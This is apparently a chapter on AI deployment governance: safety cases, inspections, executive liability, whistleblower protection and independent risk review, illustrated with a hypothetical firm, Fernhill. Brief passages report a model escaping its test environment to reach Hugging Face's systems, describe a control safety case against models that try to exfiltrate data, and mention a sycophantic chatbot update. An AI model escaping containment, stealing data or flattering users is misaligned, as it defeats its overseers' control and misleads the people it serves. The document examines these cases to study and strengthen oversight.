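Cullen recommended that every operator write a safety case. This is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An offshore safety case has to cover the company's safety management, its control of major hazards, and the means of refuge and escape. The operator remains responsible for safety, and the regulator examines the argument. HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005* confirms that operating an installation without an accepted safety case is an offence.

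This gives a commercially minded manager a reason to do safety work, because the company can't earn revenue from oil until the regulator accepts the safety case. In the multitask model, safety and production would then no longer compete for the manager's effort.

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) put the industry's costs at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. On 13 installations with enough data, planned improvements would reduce expected deaths from 4 a year to 1.19, a fall of about 70%. The figures for deaths were estimates from the operators' own safety cases, and three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. Companies had also been improving since the Piper Alpha disaster for other reasons. Nine of the 21 companies that researchers surveyed said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management.

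Outside examination produced specific changes, including new equipment and better fire protection for escape routes. By March 1995 HSE had sent operators 13 notes about problems they had to resolve before it would accept a safety case, and 575 about problems that might prevent acceptance. HSE suspected that the prospect of close examination had done at least as much good as the examination itself.

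Safety cases are meant to make operators think through their own dangers, but many companies lacked the expertise to calculate the risks and hired contractors to do it. An operator that outsources the analysis may learn little from it. Managers also complained about paperwork, and almost a quarter of workers in a survey thought that safety cases were instructions from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) to make improvements.

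### What inspections achieve

There is good evidence that inspections reduce ordinary injuries, although regular inspections didn't prevent the Piper Alpha disaster. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that inspectors had picked at random with 409 similar ones. Injury rates fell by 9.4% after an inspection, with a plausible range of about 2% to 18%, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. There was no evidence of lost jobs or sales.

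The comparison in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* was less random than the title suggests. According to the US Department of Labor's review of the study, the researchers didn't know which firms had been in the draw for inspections but weren't picked, so they had to choose comparable firms themselves. The department rated the evidence of cause and effect as moderate.

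The same researchers later studied a federal lottery covering 13,251 of the most hazardous American workplaces. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that each inspection led to 4% fewer injuries serious enough to keep people off work, or 0.8 fewer injuries, over about four years. The result was just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). It is probably an underestimate, because within the next three years inspectors also visited 24% of the workplaces that had lost the draw. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate the reduction at 2.4 serious injuries, or 9%, over five years.

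An inspection cost the government about $3,400, so preventing one serious injury cost it roughly $1,400 to $4,250, not counting what employers spent on improvements. Johnson and colleagues calculate that choosing the right workplaces to inspect could have prevented up to twice as many injuries.

These studies give some support to random outside checks on organisations that use AI, at least for faults an inspector can recognise, such as a hospital having switched off the symptom filter or left the nurse's post empty. They provide little evidence about whether an inspector could tell that a new model was dangerous, because factory inspectors look for familiar hazards and researchers can count the resulting injuries.

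### Whom an AI safety representative would serve

The workplace model needs little change to cover staff who work alongside AI. A British call centre that recognises a union already has to consult the union's safety representatives about the health and safety effects of an AI agent like Fernhill's. At the National Academies workshop, Cristina Banks argued for involving workers early in the design of AI systems, and Aiha Nguyen suggested that designers consult unions and professional organisations.

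Most of the people Fernhill's agent could harm are customers or patients. The 1974 Act protects outsiders through the employer's duty and the regulator's inspectors, but doesn't give them the representatives, right to inspect or committee seats that workers have.

Union safety representatives share the danger, know the work and are chosen by someone other than the employer. It is hard to find one person who meets all three conditions for an AI system. A patient shares the danger but can't read a test log, while an engineer at Fernhill who can read it isn't in danger and may own stock in the company. A hospital could perhaps ask a patients' organisation to appoint someone, and pay for that person's time and training. For a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, there is no obvious organisation to make the appointment.

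The representative's rights would also need translating.

| Right in a workplace | Equivalent for an AI system | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect every three months and after a substantial change | Read a random sample of conversations and incident logs, and repeat this when the model changes | Conversations contain private data, and the model may change every few weeks |
| Copy the records that safety law requires | Copy test results, lists of known faults and reasons for past launch decisions | The law may not require the company to keep them |
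| Talk to staff in private | Talk to testers without the product team present | Testers may have signed confidentiality agreements |
| Receive other necessary information | Learn how the system fails and who is affected | A company can argue that almost any detail of a model is commercially sensitive |

Even with full access, the representative might not recognise the harm. Workers and managers can usually agree that an arm is broken, but a representative who asked the users in OpenAI's trial of its sycophantic GPT-4o update might have heard few complaints. HSE's checklist lists a price of £300 for minor cuts and bruises but none for a month of bad advice from a flattering chatbot. People would also disagree about whether some effects, such as a change in users' political opinions, were harms.

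The 1974 Act excuses suppliers from responsibility for risks that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. The same exemption could excuse a great deal in AI, where developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. The Act partly addresses this problem by requiring designers and manufacturers to carry out any research needed to discover the risks of their equipment. An AI version would need a similar duty, because otherwise developers would benefit from not looking for risks.

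An oil platform also changes slowly. At the workshop, Missy Cummings said that AI's need for continuous updating and maintenance is a major risk that people often overlook. A safety argument about September's model may not hold for October's, even if the product keeps its name and appearance.

### Safety cases for AI

Several developers and researchers have nonetheless taken up the offshore approach or something like it. Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 safety framework, the company reviews a safety case before it releases a model that reaches one of the framework's danger thresholds. It also conducts these reviews for large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Mark Peters, whose organisation Battelle works with nuclear and biological hazards, suggested at the National Academies workshop that AI companies adapt established approaches such as those in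 nuclear safety.

*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example argument that an AI agent working inside the company that built it will not succeed in smuggling out sensitive data, even if it tries. A "red team", whose job is to attack the safeguards, builds models that attempt the theft in a copy of the working environment. The argument then depends on three claims: that the red team brought out the agent's full ability to steal data, that the safeguards work at least as well in real use, and that the company has estimated the remaining risk cautiously. An approver can use the sketch to see which claims to challenge. For example, the first claim is weak if the red team had only a week.

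Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because someone who has to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She recommended that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe instead. The biased valuations in the E-Settle experiment support her concern.

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the team behind the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that it was safe, because the type had flown for decades. The team missed a chance to find the fault.

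A safety case for Fernhill's agent could go wrong in the same way. Its writer might point out that the agent didn't reveal anyone else's order in 1,996 of the 2,000 simulated conversations, and explain away the four leaks as exceptions. Fernhill could ask a second team to write the strongest case against the launch, starting from those four conversations, and give the approver both documents. The second team would need as much time and access as the first, and a manager with no stake in the launch.

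An offshore regulator can keep a platform shut by refusing its safety case. An AI developer that reviews its own safety case still has to write the argument down, but it has no outsider to convince, and the executive who wants the launch may also decide whether the argument is good enough. Companies that sign the European code for general-purpose AI models send the EU's AI Office a report justifying the release of each of their riskiest models, but the code does not require them to wait for the office to accept the report before releasing the model.

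## Personal liability and protection for objectors

An executive who approves a launch on a weak safety case may never be penalised personally, even if the company is. The law can change that by making whoever gives a careless approval personally liable. It can also protect objectors from losing their jobs over an honest refusal.

### When six people share a decision

Liability means that a court or regulator can make a person pay damages or a fine, ban them from a role, or in some cases send them to prison. Accountability means having to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences, which may be no worse than a poor annual rating. Blame is other people's opinion that someone was at fault, and it can fall on a person who had no power over the decision.

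Fernhill's launch could lead to a lot of blame but very little liability, because all six people involved can truthfully point to someone else's part in it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. More signatures can make it worse, because each signatory may be reassured by the others. One named person who has to answer for the launch has a reason to find out what everyone else checked.

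### Prosecuting managers

Section 37 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 lets prosecutors charge a director or senior manager when the company commits a safety offence with their consent or connivance, or through their neglect. According to HSE's *Proceedings against director, manager, secretary or other similar officer*, consent means the person knew the material facts and agreed to carry on. Neglect can cover someone who didn't know but should have. HSE's *Legal responsibilities of employers* explains that directors can't escape a charge of neglect by arranging the business so that bad news never reaches them.

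Personal liability depends on a person's authority, whatever their title. An appeal court overturned a bookshop manager's convictions under a similar fire-safety law because he only ran the shop from day to day. The judge said the offence was "not meant to strike at underlings". In Scotland, prosecutors won a case against a council's director of roads, who had failed to write a safety policy the council told him to produce. If a version of Fernhill's agent injured hospital patients and the Act applied, the chief product officer would be at greater risk of personal liability than the risk reviewer.

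Prosecutions are rare. HSE brought 29 cases under section 37 in 2018–19 and won 23, according to the lawyers Verrico and Steele in *Most recent HSE statistics show limited action against management*. Nine of those convicted received prison sentences of up to ten months, some of them suspended, and courts banned four from being directors for three to seven years. The two lawyers could not trace anyone from a large company among those convicted. Neglect is much easier to prove in a small firm, where one person often makes the decision and sees its effects.

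Baker reports in *UK safety regulator responds in full to fewer than a quarter of FOI requests* that HSE's prosecutions of all kinds fell from 521 in 2017/18 to 248 in 2023/24.

A rare penalty has to be very large to outweigh a bonus. Under the sales-only plan, launching on time with the leak unrepaired would add £33,000 to the chief product officer's bonus. Suppose the harm comes to light 30% of the time, and one such case in ten leads to a personal penalty. The overall chance is 3%, so the penalty must exceed

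£33,000 ÷ 0.03 = £1.1 million

If an officer expected to split the penalty equally with five colleagues, the total would need to be £6.6 million. Few people can pay such sums, which is an argument for penalties like prison or a ban from directorships. Executives may fear those penalties more than the statistics justify.

### Named responsibility in British banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators struggled to penalise senior bankers because responsibility was spread across committees. Since 2016, the Senior Managers Regime has required banks to assign their main activities to named senior managers, so that responsibility is clear before anything goes wrong. Each manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. The regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), must approve the managers before they start.

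If a bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulators can penalise that manager, but only if they show that the manager failed to take the steps that could reasonably be expected of someone in that position. Parliament dropped an earlier plan that would have required managers to prove their own innocence. Pay rules also require banks to be able to cut or reclaim the bonuses of managers who fail in their responsibilities.

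One case closely resembles an AI deployment decision. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform run by a sister company, and many lost access to their accounts. The PRA later fined TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed the supplier properly, which included getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready. A bank that buys Fernhill's agent might similarly rely on Fernhill's tests, and under the regime a named manager would have to explain why that was reasonable.

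Such cases are uncommon. *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years* (Sheen) reports 34 FCA investigations and one successful action. In 2018, before the regime had penalised any executive for a bad launch, the regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 over his attempt to identify an objector who had written an anonymous letter.

The regime's effect on everyday behaviour may matter more than the number of fines. In the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), about 95% of the firms surveyed reported a positive effect on individuals' behaviour. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, points out that the survey covered 120 firms, less than 10% of those under the regime. The firms were also answering their own regulator, so they may have been reluctant to say that the regime had failed. The survey supports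 the claim that managers noticed the regime, but it can't show that they made better decisions.

The Treasury and both regulators now aim to halve the regime's administrative burden while keeping individual accountability, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms*. Most of the FCA's first changes took effect on 24 April 2026, covering matters such as criminal record checks and updating responsibility statements. Larger cuts need legislation, and Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reported in July that the bill had reached committee stage in the House of Lords.

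### What Boeing's directors faced

American company law places a weaker duty on directors. In Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors for failing to oversee the company, but they must show bad faith, not just carelessness. Directors act in bad faith if they make no real attempt to set up a system for reporting major risks, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. The court in the Boeing case called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law" on which to win (Mondaq, 2021).

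Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no proper means of overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored warning signs between the two. In September 2021 a court let most of the claims against the directors proceed, according to The D&O Diary (2021). It dismissed the claims against the company's officers, the executives who ran the business, as Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* explains. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, however, the same court held that officers also have a duty of oversight within their own areas.

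The Boeing directors settled for $237.5 million, so the allegations never went to trial. Insurers paid the money to Boeing, because shareholders had sued on the company's behalf. The families of the dead had to bring their own claims. The case may still have frightened directors elsewhere, since few want to spend years as defendants even if someone else pays.

The duty gives an AI company's directors a reason to ask for regular safety reports. It does little to discourage them from approving a launch after reading a worrying report, so long as they act in good faith, because courts leave that choice to the directors' business judgement.

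### Defensive paperwork and reluctant managers

Critics argue that people who fear liability will protect themselves before they protect anyone else. After the Boeing ruling, the law firm Weil Gotshal reminded directors to document their oversight in a form they could produce when shareholders demanded records (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks*, 2021). A board can follow this sensible advice without making its aircraft any safer. At Fernhill, a nervous approver might order another 5,000 simulated conversations because a thick file would make them look careful, even though the existing tests had found the leaks.

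Liability may also deter good candidates. HSE itself warns that poorly judged prosecutions could make directors refuse explicit responsibility for safety. DLA Piper's summary of the PRA evaluation mentions a lack of diversity in recruitment as an unintended consequence of the banking regime. Firms may have chosen candidates with conventional careers because those appointments are easier to defend.

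The usual reply is that, under a reasonable-steps rule, an approver who commissioned suitable tests, read the results and gave honest reasons has a defence even if the system later causes harm. Some of the paperwork is also useful. A page recording who knew about the four leaks and who chose to keep access to order histories would have made it harder for the people in Fernhill's meeting to go ahead without thinking the decision through.

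Both sides probably overstate their case. A regime with one successful action in nearly five years is unlikely to drive many able people out of banking or to deter an executive who knows the odds. Writing down the name of one responsible person before the launch is the easiest part of the regime to adopt and has the best chance of helping.

### Refusing and stopping work

Liability affects only people who approve a deployment. Someone who wants to refuse needs to know what will happen to them afterwards, a question workplace law has addressed for decades.

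In 1974, two maintenance workers at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio refused to step onto a wire screen high above the floor. A colleague had died falling through it less than two weeks earlier. Their foreman sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift, and the company put written reprimands in their files. In 1980 the US Supreme Court upheld the federal rule that protected them. The rule applies when a worker reasonably fears death or serious injury and has neither a reasonable alternative nor time to call an inspector.

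British law also protects people who leave or refuse work because they reasonably believe there is serious and imminent danger, or who take appropriate steps to protect others from it. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef refused to cook chicken that he thought was unfit to eat, and walked out. The appeal tribunal held that the "other persons" workers may protect include members of the public. The chef's position was roughly that of an AI approver, since the danger was to the customers.

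A tribunal could reasonably decide that the law on imminent danger doesn't cover an AI agent that occasionally misses an urgent message, because the agent might not harm a patient until months after launch. Bad chicken, by contrast, makes people ill that evening. Smith (2026) describes a different test in California, where the general whistleblower law protects employees who refuse to do something illegal. That helps an approver only if the launch would break a law.

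Stop-work authority is a broader rule that anyone on a site may halt a job they believe is unsafe, without punishment. Since 2013, American regulations have required offshore oil operators to give it to everyone on an installation. An AI company could adopt the same rule, but a stoppage on a rig may last an hour, while Fernhill's evaluation lead wanted three weeks. People will also hesitate to use the authority if doing so lowers their pay. Fernhill could exclude safety shutdowns from its head of operations' target at almost no cost.

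### OpenAI's exit agreements

Staff at AI companies can put a lot of money at risk by objecting. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million of vested equity (stock he had already earned) by refusing to sign the company's exit agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after media coverage and that the law had offered him little protection.

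The agreement contained a non-disparagement clause, a promise never to criticise the company, and it barred people from revealing that it existed. After the news site Vox published the terms in May 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision on cancelling equity. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested stock, removed the clause from its standard exit papers, and released most of those who had already signed.

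In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns. They also said that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws protect reports of illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were still legal.

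The dispute shows that paying approvers in stock also lets a company punish an evaluator directly for a warning, if it can cancel the evaluator's holding. Publicity solved the problem for OpenAI's former staff, but it would be less likely to help an evaluator at a company that journalists don't follow.

### Laws for AI staff who speak up

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law with whistleblower protection written for staff at developers of the most powerful models. Developers may not retaliate against protected staff who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, or use contracts to prevent such reports. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports.

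According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, all employees are protected when they report violations of SB 53, but only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are protected when they report catastrophic dangers that break no law. The legal definition of a catastrophic risk, reproduced in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, requires that a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An evaluator's concern that a model would kill 20 people would not meet this threshold. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed who qualifies for protection.

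New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but has no whistleblower clause. The state's general labour law already protects private-sector workers who report, or refuse to take part in, anything they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Although legislators didn't write this law for AI, it covers more AI risks than SB 53 does.

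In the European Union, the whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Once a worker shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that the harm had another cause. This rule matters because an employer's motives are hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and other employees may form their own views about why she was fired.

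| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | Main remedy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers; only safety staff for dangers that are legal | Violations of SB 53; catastrophic risk | Court orders and legal fees | In force |
| New York, general labour law | Employees, former employees and many contractors | Illegal acts; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Reinstatement, lost pay and damages | In force |
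| EU whistleblower directive | Staff, former staff, contractors and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | Compensation and interim relief under national law | Applies to the AI Act since August 2026 |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | AI staff | Illegal acts; substantial and specific danger, including to national security | Reinstatement and double back pay | Bill |

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025, and it was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly identical terms that also covered contractors. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. To illustrate the gap it would fill, they cited an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached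 the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had warned the government of that danger beforehand.

In October 2026, three members of the House introduced a separate bill to protect whistleblowers among current and former workers at companies overseen by the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection regulator (Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026).

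Congress could also weaken existing protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would do so too. Depending on the final wording, Congress could override California's protections before anyone has tested them in court.

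### Told to sign by Friday

Suppose the safety lead at a British hospital group has to sign a form before the group can switch on Fernhill's agent. On Tuesday the operations director, who has a cost-cutting target, tells the lead to sign by Friday and to drop the nurse who would have read the other messages about health. The lead thinks patients will come to harm.

The lead's most useful step that week is to write to the director, describing the missed messages and what the nurse would prevent. The director would then struggle to claim ignorance of the material facts under section 37. The letter takes the lead an hour and makes a careless approval riskier for the person demanding it. The letter may still fail if the director knows how seldom HSE prosecutes managers of large organisations.

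British whistleblower law protects the letter because the lead reasonably believes that someone's health is likely to be in danger. But the lead can use that protection only after a reprisal. If the hospital group sacks the lead for writing the letter, the lead has seven days to ask an employment tribunal for interim relief. This can keep their salary going until a full hearing, but the tribunal can't keep the agent switched off in the meantime.

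Penalties for the people in charge take longer still. Abarca's fine came five years after TSB's failed launch, and the Boeing settlement came three years after the first crash. These cases can influence Friday's decision only if the operations director has heard of them and can imagine being penalised too. Similarly, SB 53 would protect an evaluator at a Californian developer who warned the attorney general about a catastrophic risk, but it gives the attorney general no power to halt the release.

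A rule inside the hospital group could take effect by Friday. It would keep the agent off until the safety lead signs, and let only a named executive overrule the lead, in writing and with reasons. The lead could then object by leaving the form unsigned, and the operations director would have to find an executive willing to put their name to dropping the nurse.

The lead could still be punished through the next annual rating. A dismissal on the following Monday would look like retaliation, but a mediocre rating nine months later would be very hard to connect to the unsigned form, especially if the operations director writes the rating.

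## Independent risk and audit roles

Large organisations try to protect reviewers from that kind of pressure by putting them in control functions such as risk, compliance or internal audit, which don't sell or build anything. Almost all of these organisations call the functions independent, but that can mean anything from reviewers sitting at a separate desk to only the board being able to remove them.

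### Who controls the reviewer's job

A reviewer's job title shows less about their independence than who controls each thing they need or could lose. Suppose Fernhill worked out who controls each of these things for its risk reviewer.

| Question | Fernhill now | A more independent arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the reviewer? | Chief product officer | A board committee |
| Who sets the reviewer's pay and rating? | Chief product officer | The same committee |
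| Who decides on promotion? | Chief product officer, usually into product jobs | Head of risk, with senior posts outside the product team |
| Who can dismiss the reviewer? | Chief product officer | The committee, giving written reasons |
| Who sets the testing budget? | Product department | Finance department, a year ahead |
| Who hears an appeal? | Chief executive, who has a growth target | A director with no launch bonus |

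Promotion is an easily overlooked incentive. A reviewer who hopes to become a product manager has a reason to please the product team, even if nobody there can affect their salary. Reviewers also need a budget, because even a reviewer nobody can fire cannot stop a bad launch without money to test the system.

Paul Moore, head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that the chief executive had dismissed him after he warned the bank about its sales culture. HBOS replied that the accounting firm KPMG had investigated his claims and found no merit in them. Whoever was right, the chief executive whose strategy Moore criticised had the power to remove him, and other risk staff could see that.

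An outsider can check the answers by asking what happened to the last person who objected. If nobody has objected for three years, product teams may be fixing problems before the review, or reviewers may have given up. The outsider can tell which only by reading the files from past launches.

### The three lines

Many companies organise their control functions into "three lines", formerly called the "three lines of defence". *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains the version used by the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body. The people in the first line provide the product and are responsible for its risks. The second line consists of risk and compliance staff, who help and challenge the first. The third line, internal audit, checks the other two and reports to the board, while the first and second lines are part of management.

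At Fernhill, the product manager and the chief product officer are the first line and the risk reviewer is the second. It has no third line, so nobody has the job of checking how many of the reviewer's conditions were kept in the last ten launches.

Schuett suggests how an AI developer could fill these roles. The manager of each product, or the lead researcher on each project at a research laboratory, would be responsible for its risks, and the executive in charge of products or research would have ultimate responsibility. A chief risk officer would report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, so that bad news could reach the board without going through the chief executive. In 2022 Schuett found no public sign that the big technology companies or the AI laboratories had adopted the model, although the big companies seemed to have internal auditors.

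The three lines of defence model is very popular outside the AI industry. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. But Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk. The nearest evidence concerns internal audit alone. One survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. The sample is small, and passing an audit may make managers feel safer without reducing the risk.

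The most serious criticism is that the model blurs responsibility. Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the model had given banks "a wholly misplaced sense of security", and that risk and audit staff had lacked the status to challenge the people making money. Fernhill has the same problem of many hands, because its evaluation lead can assume that the reviewer will insist on a repair, while the chief product officer can assume that an agent the reviewer has seen must be safe enough.

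Schuett lists other criticisms of the model. Second-line staff work closely with the people chasing profit and may come to share their appetite for risk, or they may lack the expertise to argue. They may also not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Schuett takes these criticisms seriously but thinks the model can still work if a company implements it well. That is probably fair, though it makes the model hard to refute. A company can keep responsibility clearer by letting the second line object but never "approve". The executive who wants the launch then has to sign for it alone, with the objection attached.

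### What an internal auditor could find

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, defines internal audit as a unit that evaluates how well a company manages risk, is organisationally separate from senior management, and usually reports to the board's audit committee, so not every audit by a company's own staff counts. The unit's staff could tell directors which precautions don't work, and employees could bring concerns to the unit.

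An auditor often doesn't need to keep up with the engineers on a new model. OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model that got into Hugging Face's systems in 2026. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). An auditor would probably not have made a better estimate, but could have asked for a list of every model under training or test, found the ones that nobody was monitoring, and asked who had decided that and why.

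OpenAI now requires monitoring when it trains its most capable models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing required. This gives a research team with a deadline a reason to want an exemption, so someone outside the team should decide whether it gets one.

Schuett admits that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on the auditors' skill. It also tends to examine past decisions. A four-month audit can establish whether last spring's launches followed the rules, but Fernhill's reviewer needs help before 30 September.

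### Effective challenge

In 2011 two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance (SR 11-7) on the statistical models that banks use to price loans and estimate losses. They called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. They said this depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence.

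Incentives to challenge a model are stronger when the challengers are separate from its developers and when pay and company culture reward them for finding faults. Competence means having enough technical skill to criticise the model. Influence comes from formal authority, standing within the bank and the support of senior managers. The same principles applied to models that a bank had bought, so it could not rely solely on a supplier such as Fernhill to check them.

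The three conditions work like hurdles in a row. The reviewer has to spot a fault, be willing to raise it, and persuade the company to act. Suppose Fernhill's reviewer spots 80% of serious faults, raises half of those, and gets action on half of the ones raised:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20%

Perfect technical training would increase this to only 25% (1 × 0.5 × 0.5). If a board committee rated the reviewer instead, and the reviewer then raised 90% of the faults they found, the company would fix 36% (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5). These percentages are invented, but a company that keeps training its reviewers while the chief product officer still rates them is probably working on the wrong problem.

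The 2011 guidance is more useful as a source of ideas than as a statement of current rules, because regulators have moved to relax it. In October 2025 the OCC told community banks that it did not require annual model validation, and described this as part of a wider review of the guidance. Some of this is reasonable, since a small bank with one simple model doesn't need a department to challenge that model. But the people who check a model still need incentives, competence and influence, however often they check it.

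### Chief risk officers and bank results

Ellul and Yerramilli tried to measure whether a risk officer's standing makes a difference by building an index of risk management at American bank groups. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid executives, and earned a lot relative to the chief executive. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee met often and had a member with finance experience. Banks that scored well before the 2007–08 crisis had fewer bad loans and better share returns during it.

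Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and returns on equity during the financial crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else, though this mostly meant smaller losses. Conventional signs of good governance, such as a high proportion of independent directors, did not predict better results in the same way.

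Like the figures on risk managers' pay, these are only correlations. Ellul and Yerramilli used each bank's score from the year before to predict its results, which helps to rule out good results as the cause of a strong risk officer, but a prudent board could still have produced both.

The studies also measure success mainly by what happened to the bank and its shareholders. They don't show whether a strong risk officer prevents harm to outsiders that never shows up in the company's accounts.

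### How Boeing employees certified the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, has long delegated some of its checks to engineers employed by manufacturers. Under an older arrangement, the FAA appointed these engineers individually and they reported to it directly. From 2009, Boeing chose its own engineers for this role under an FAA-approved procedure, and they reported to the FAA through a unit inside Boeing. About 1,500 Boeing employees belonged to the unit, and the FAA office that supervised them had only a few dozen staff.

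The engineers who checked the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf drew Boeing salaries and depended on Boeing for their careers. Many also did ordinary engineering work, under managers with schedules to meet. Both the schedule and pilot training mattered a great deal to Boeing. According to the final report of the House of Representatives' transport committee, published in September 2020, the company had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training for the MAX.

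Both crashes involved MCAS, software that relied on a single sensor and could push the aircraft's nose down. The committee describes a 2013 meeting at which Boeing staff worried that calling MCAS a new function would lead to more certification work and pilot training. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and an engineer with delegated authority agreed. In an earlier simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. The committee found that engineers with delegated authority knew about this, but found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA.

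In 2016 Boeing surveyed the employees who did this work. Of those who replied, 39% had perceived undue pressure and 29% were worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. The survey doesn't connect the pressure to any particular decision about MCAS, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. Still, Boeing had these figures about two years before the first crash. Several years later, after both crashes, the FAA questioned a small sample of the unit's members, and 35% reported similar problems.

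Who paid the engineers was only part of the problem. The FAA's own staff understood MCAS poorly, partly because Boeing had spread the information about it across different documents. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against FAA specialists, for example over how well the MAX's rudder cables were protected. Those specialists didn't work for Boeing, but their superiors at the FAA could still overrule them. They had the incentive and competence for effective challenge but lacked the influence.

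In December 2020, Congress changed the law to require the FAA to approve each engineer whom a manufacturer selects, let the engineers speak directly to FAA advisers, and allow the FAA to fine a company whose managers interfere with them. Boeing also moved the engineers under different managers. In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that the new structure was better but still left room for retaliation, particularly through salaries and the ranking that decides who is furloughed first. A law can forbid managers to pressure engineers, but retaliation through pay is hard to identify because a small rise in a bad year may not be a punishment.

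In 2019 the FAA also took back from Boeing the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue the certificates in alternate weeks. FAA inspectors can compare what they find in their own weeks with what Boeing reports in the others. This is similar to the check in Gujarat, where the outside agency repeated some of the auditors' readings.

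Staff who write the risk reports that AI developers send to the EU's AI Office are in much the same position as Boeing's engineers. Their employer pays them, and a regulator relies on what they write. The FAA had to certify the aircraft before airlines could fly it, but the European code does not require the AI Office's approval before a release.

### Reviewers at four AI companies

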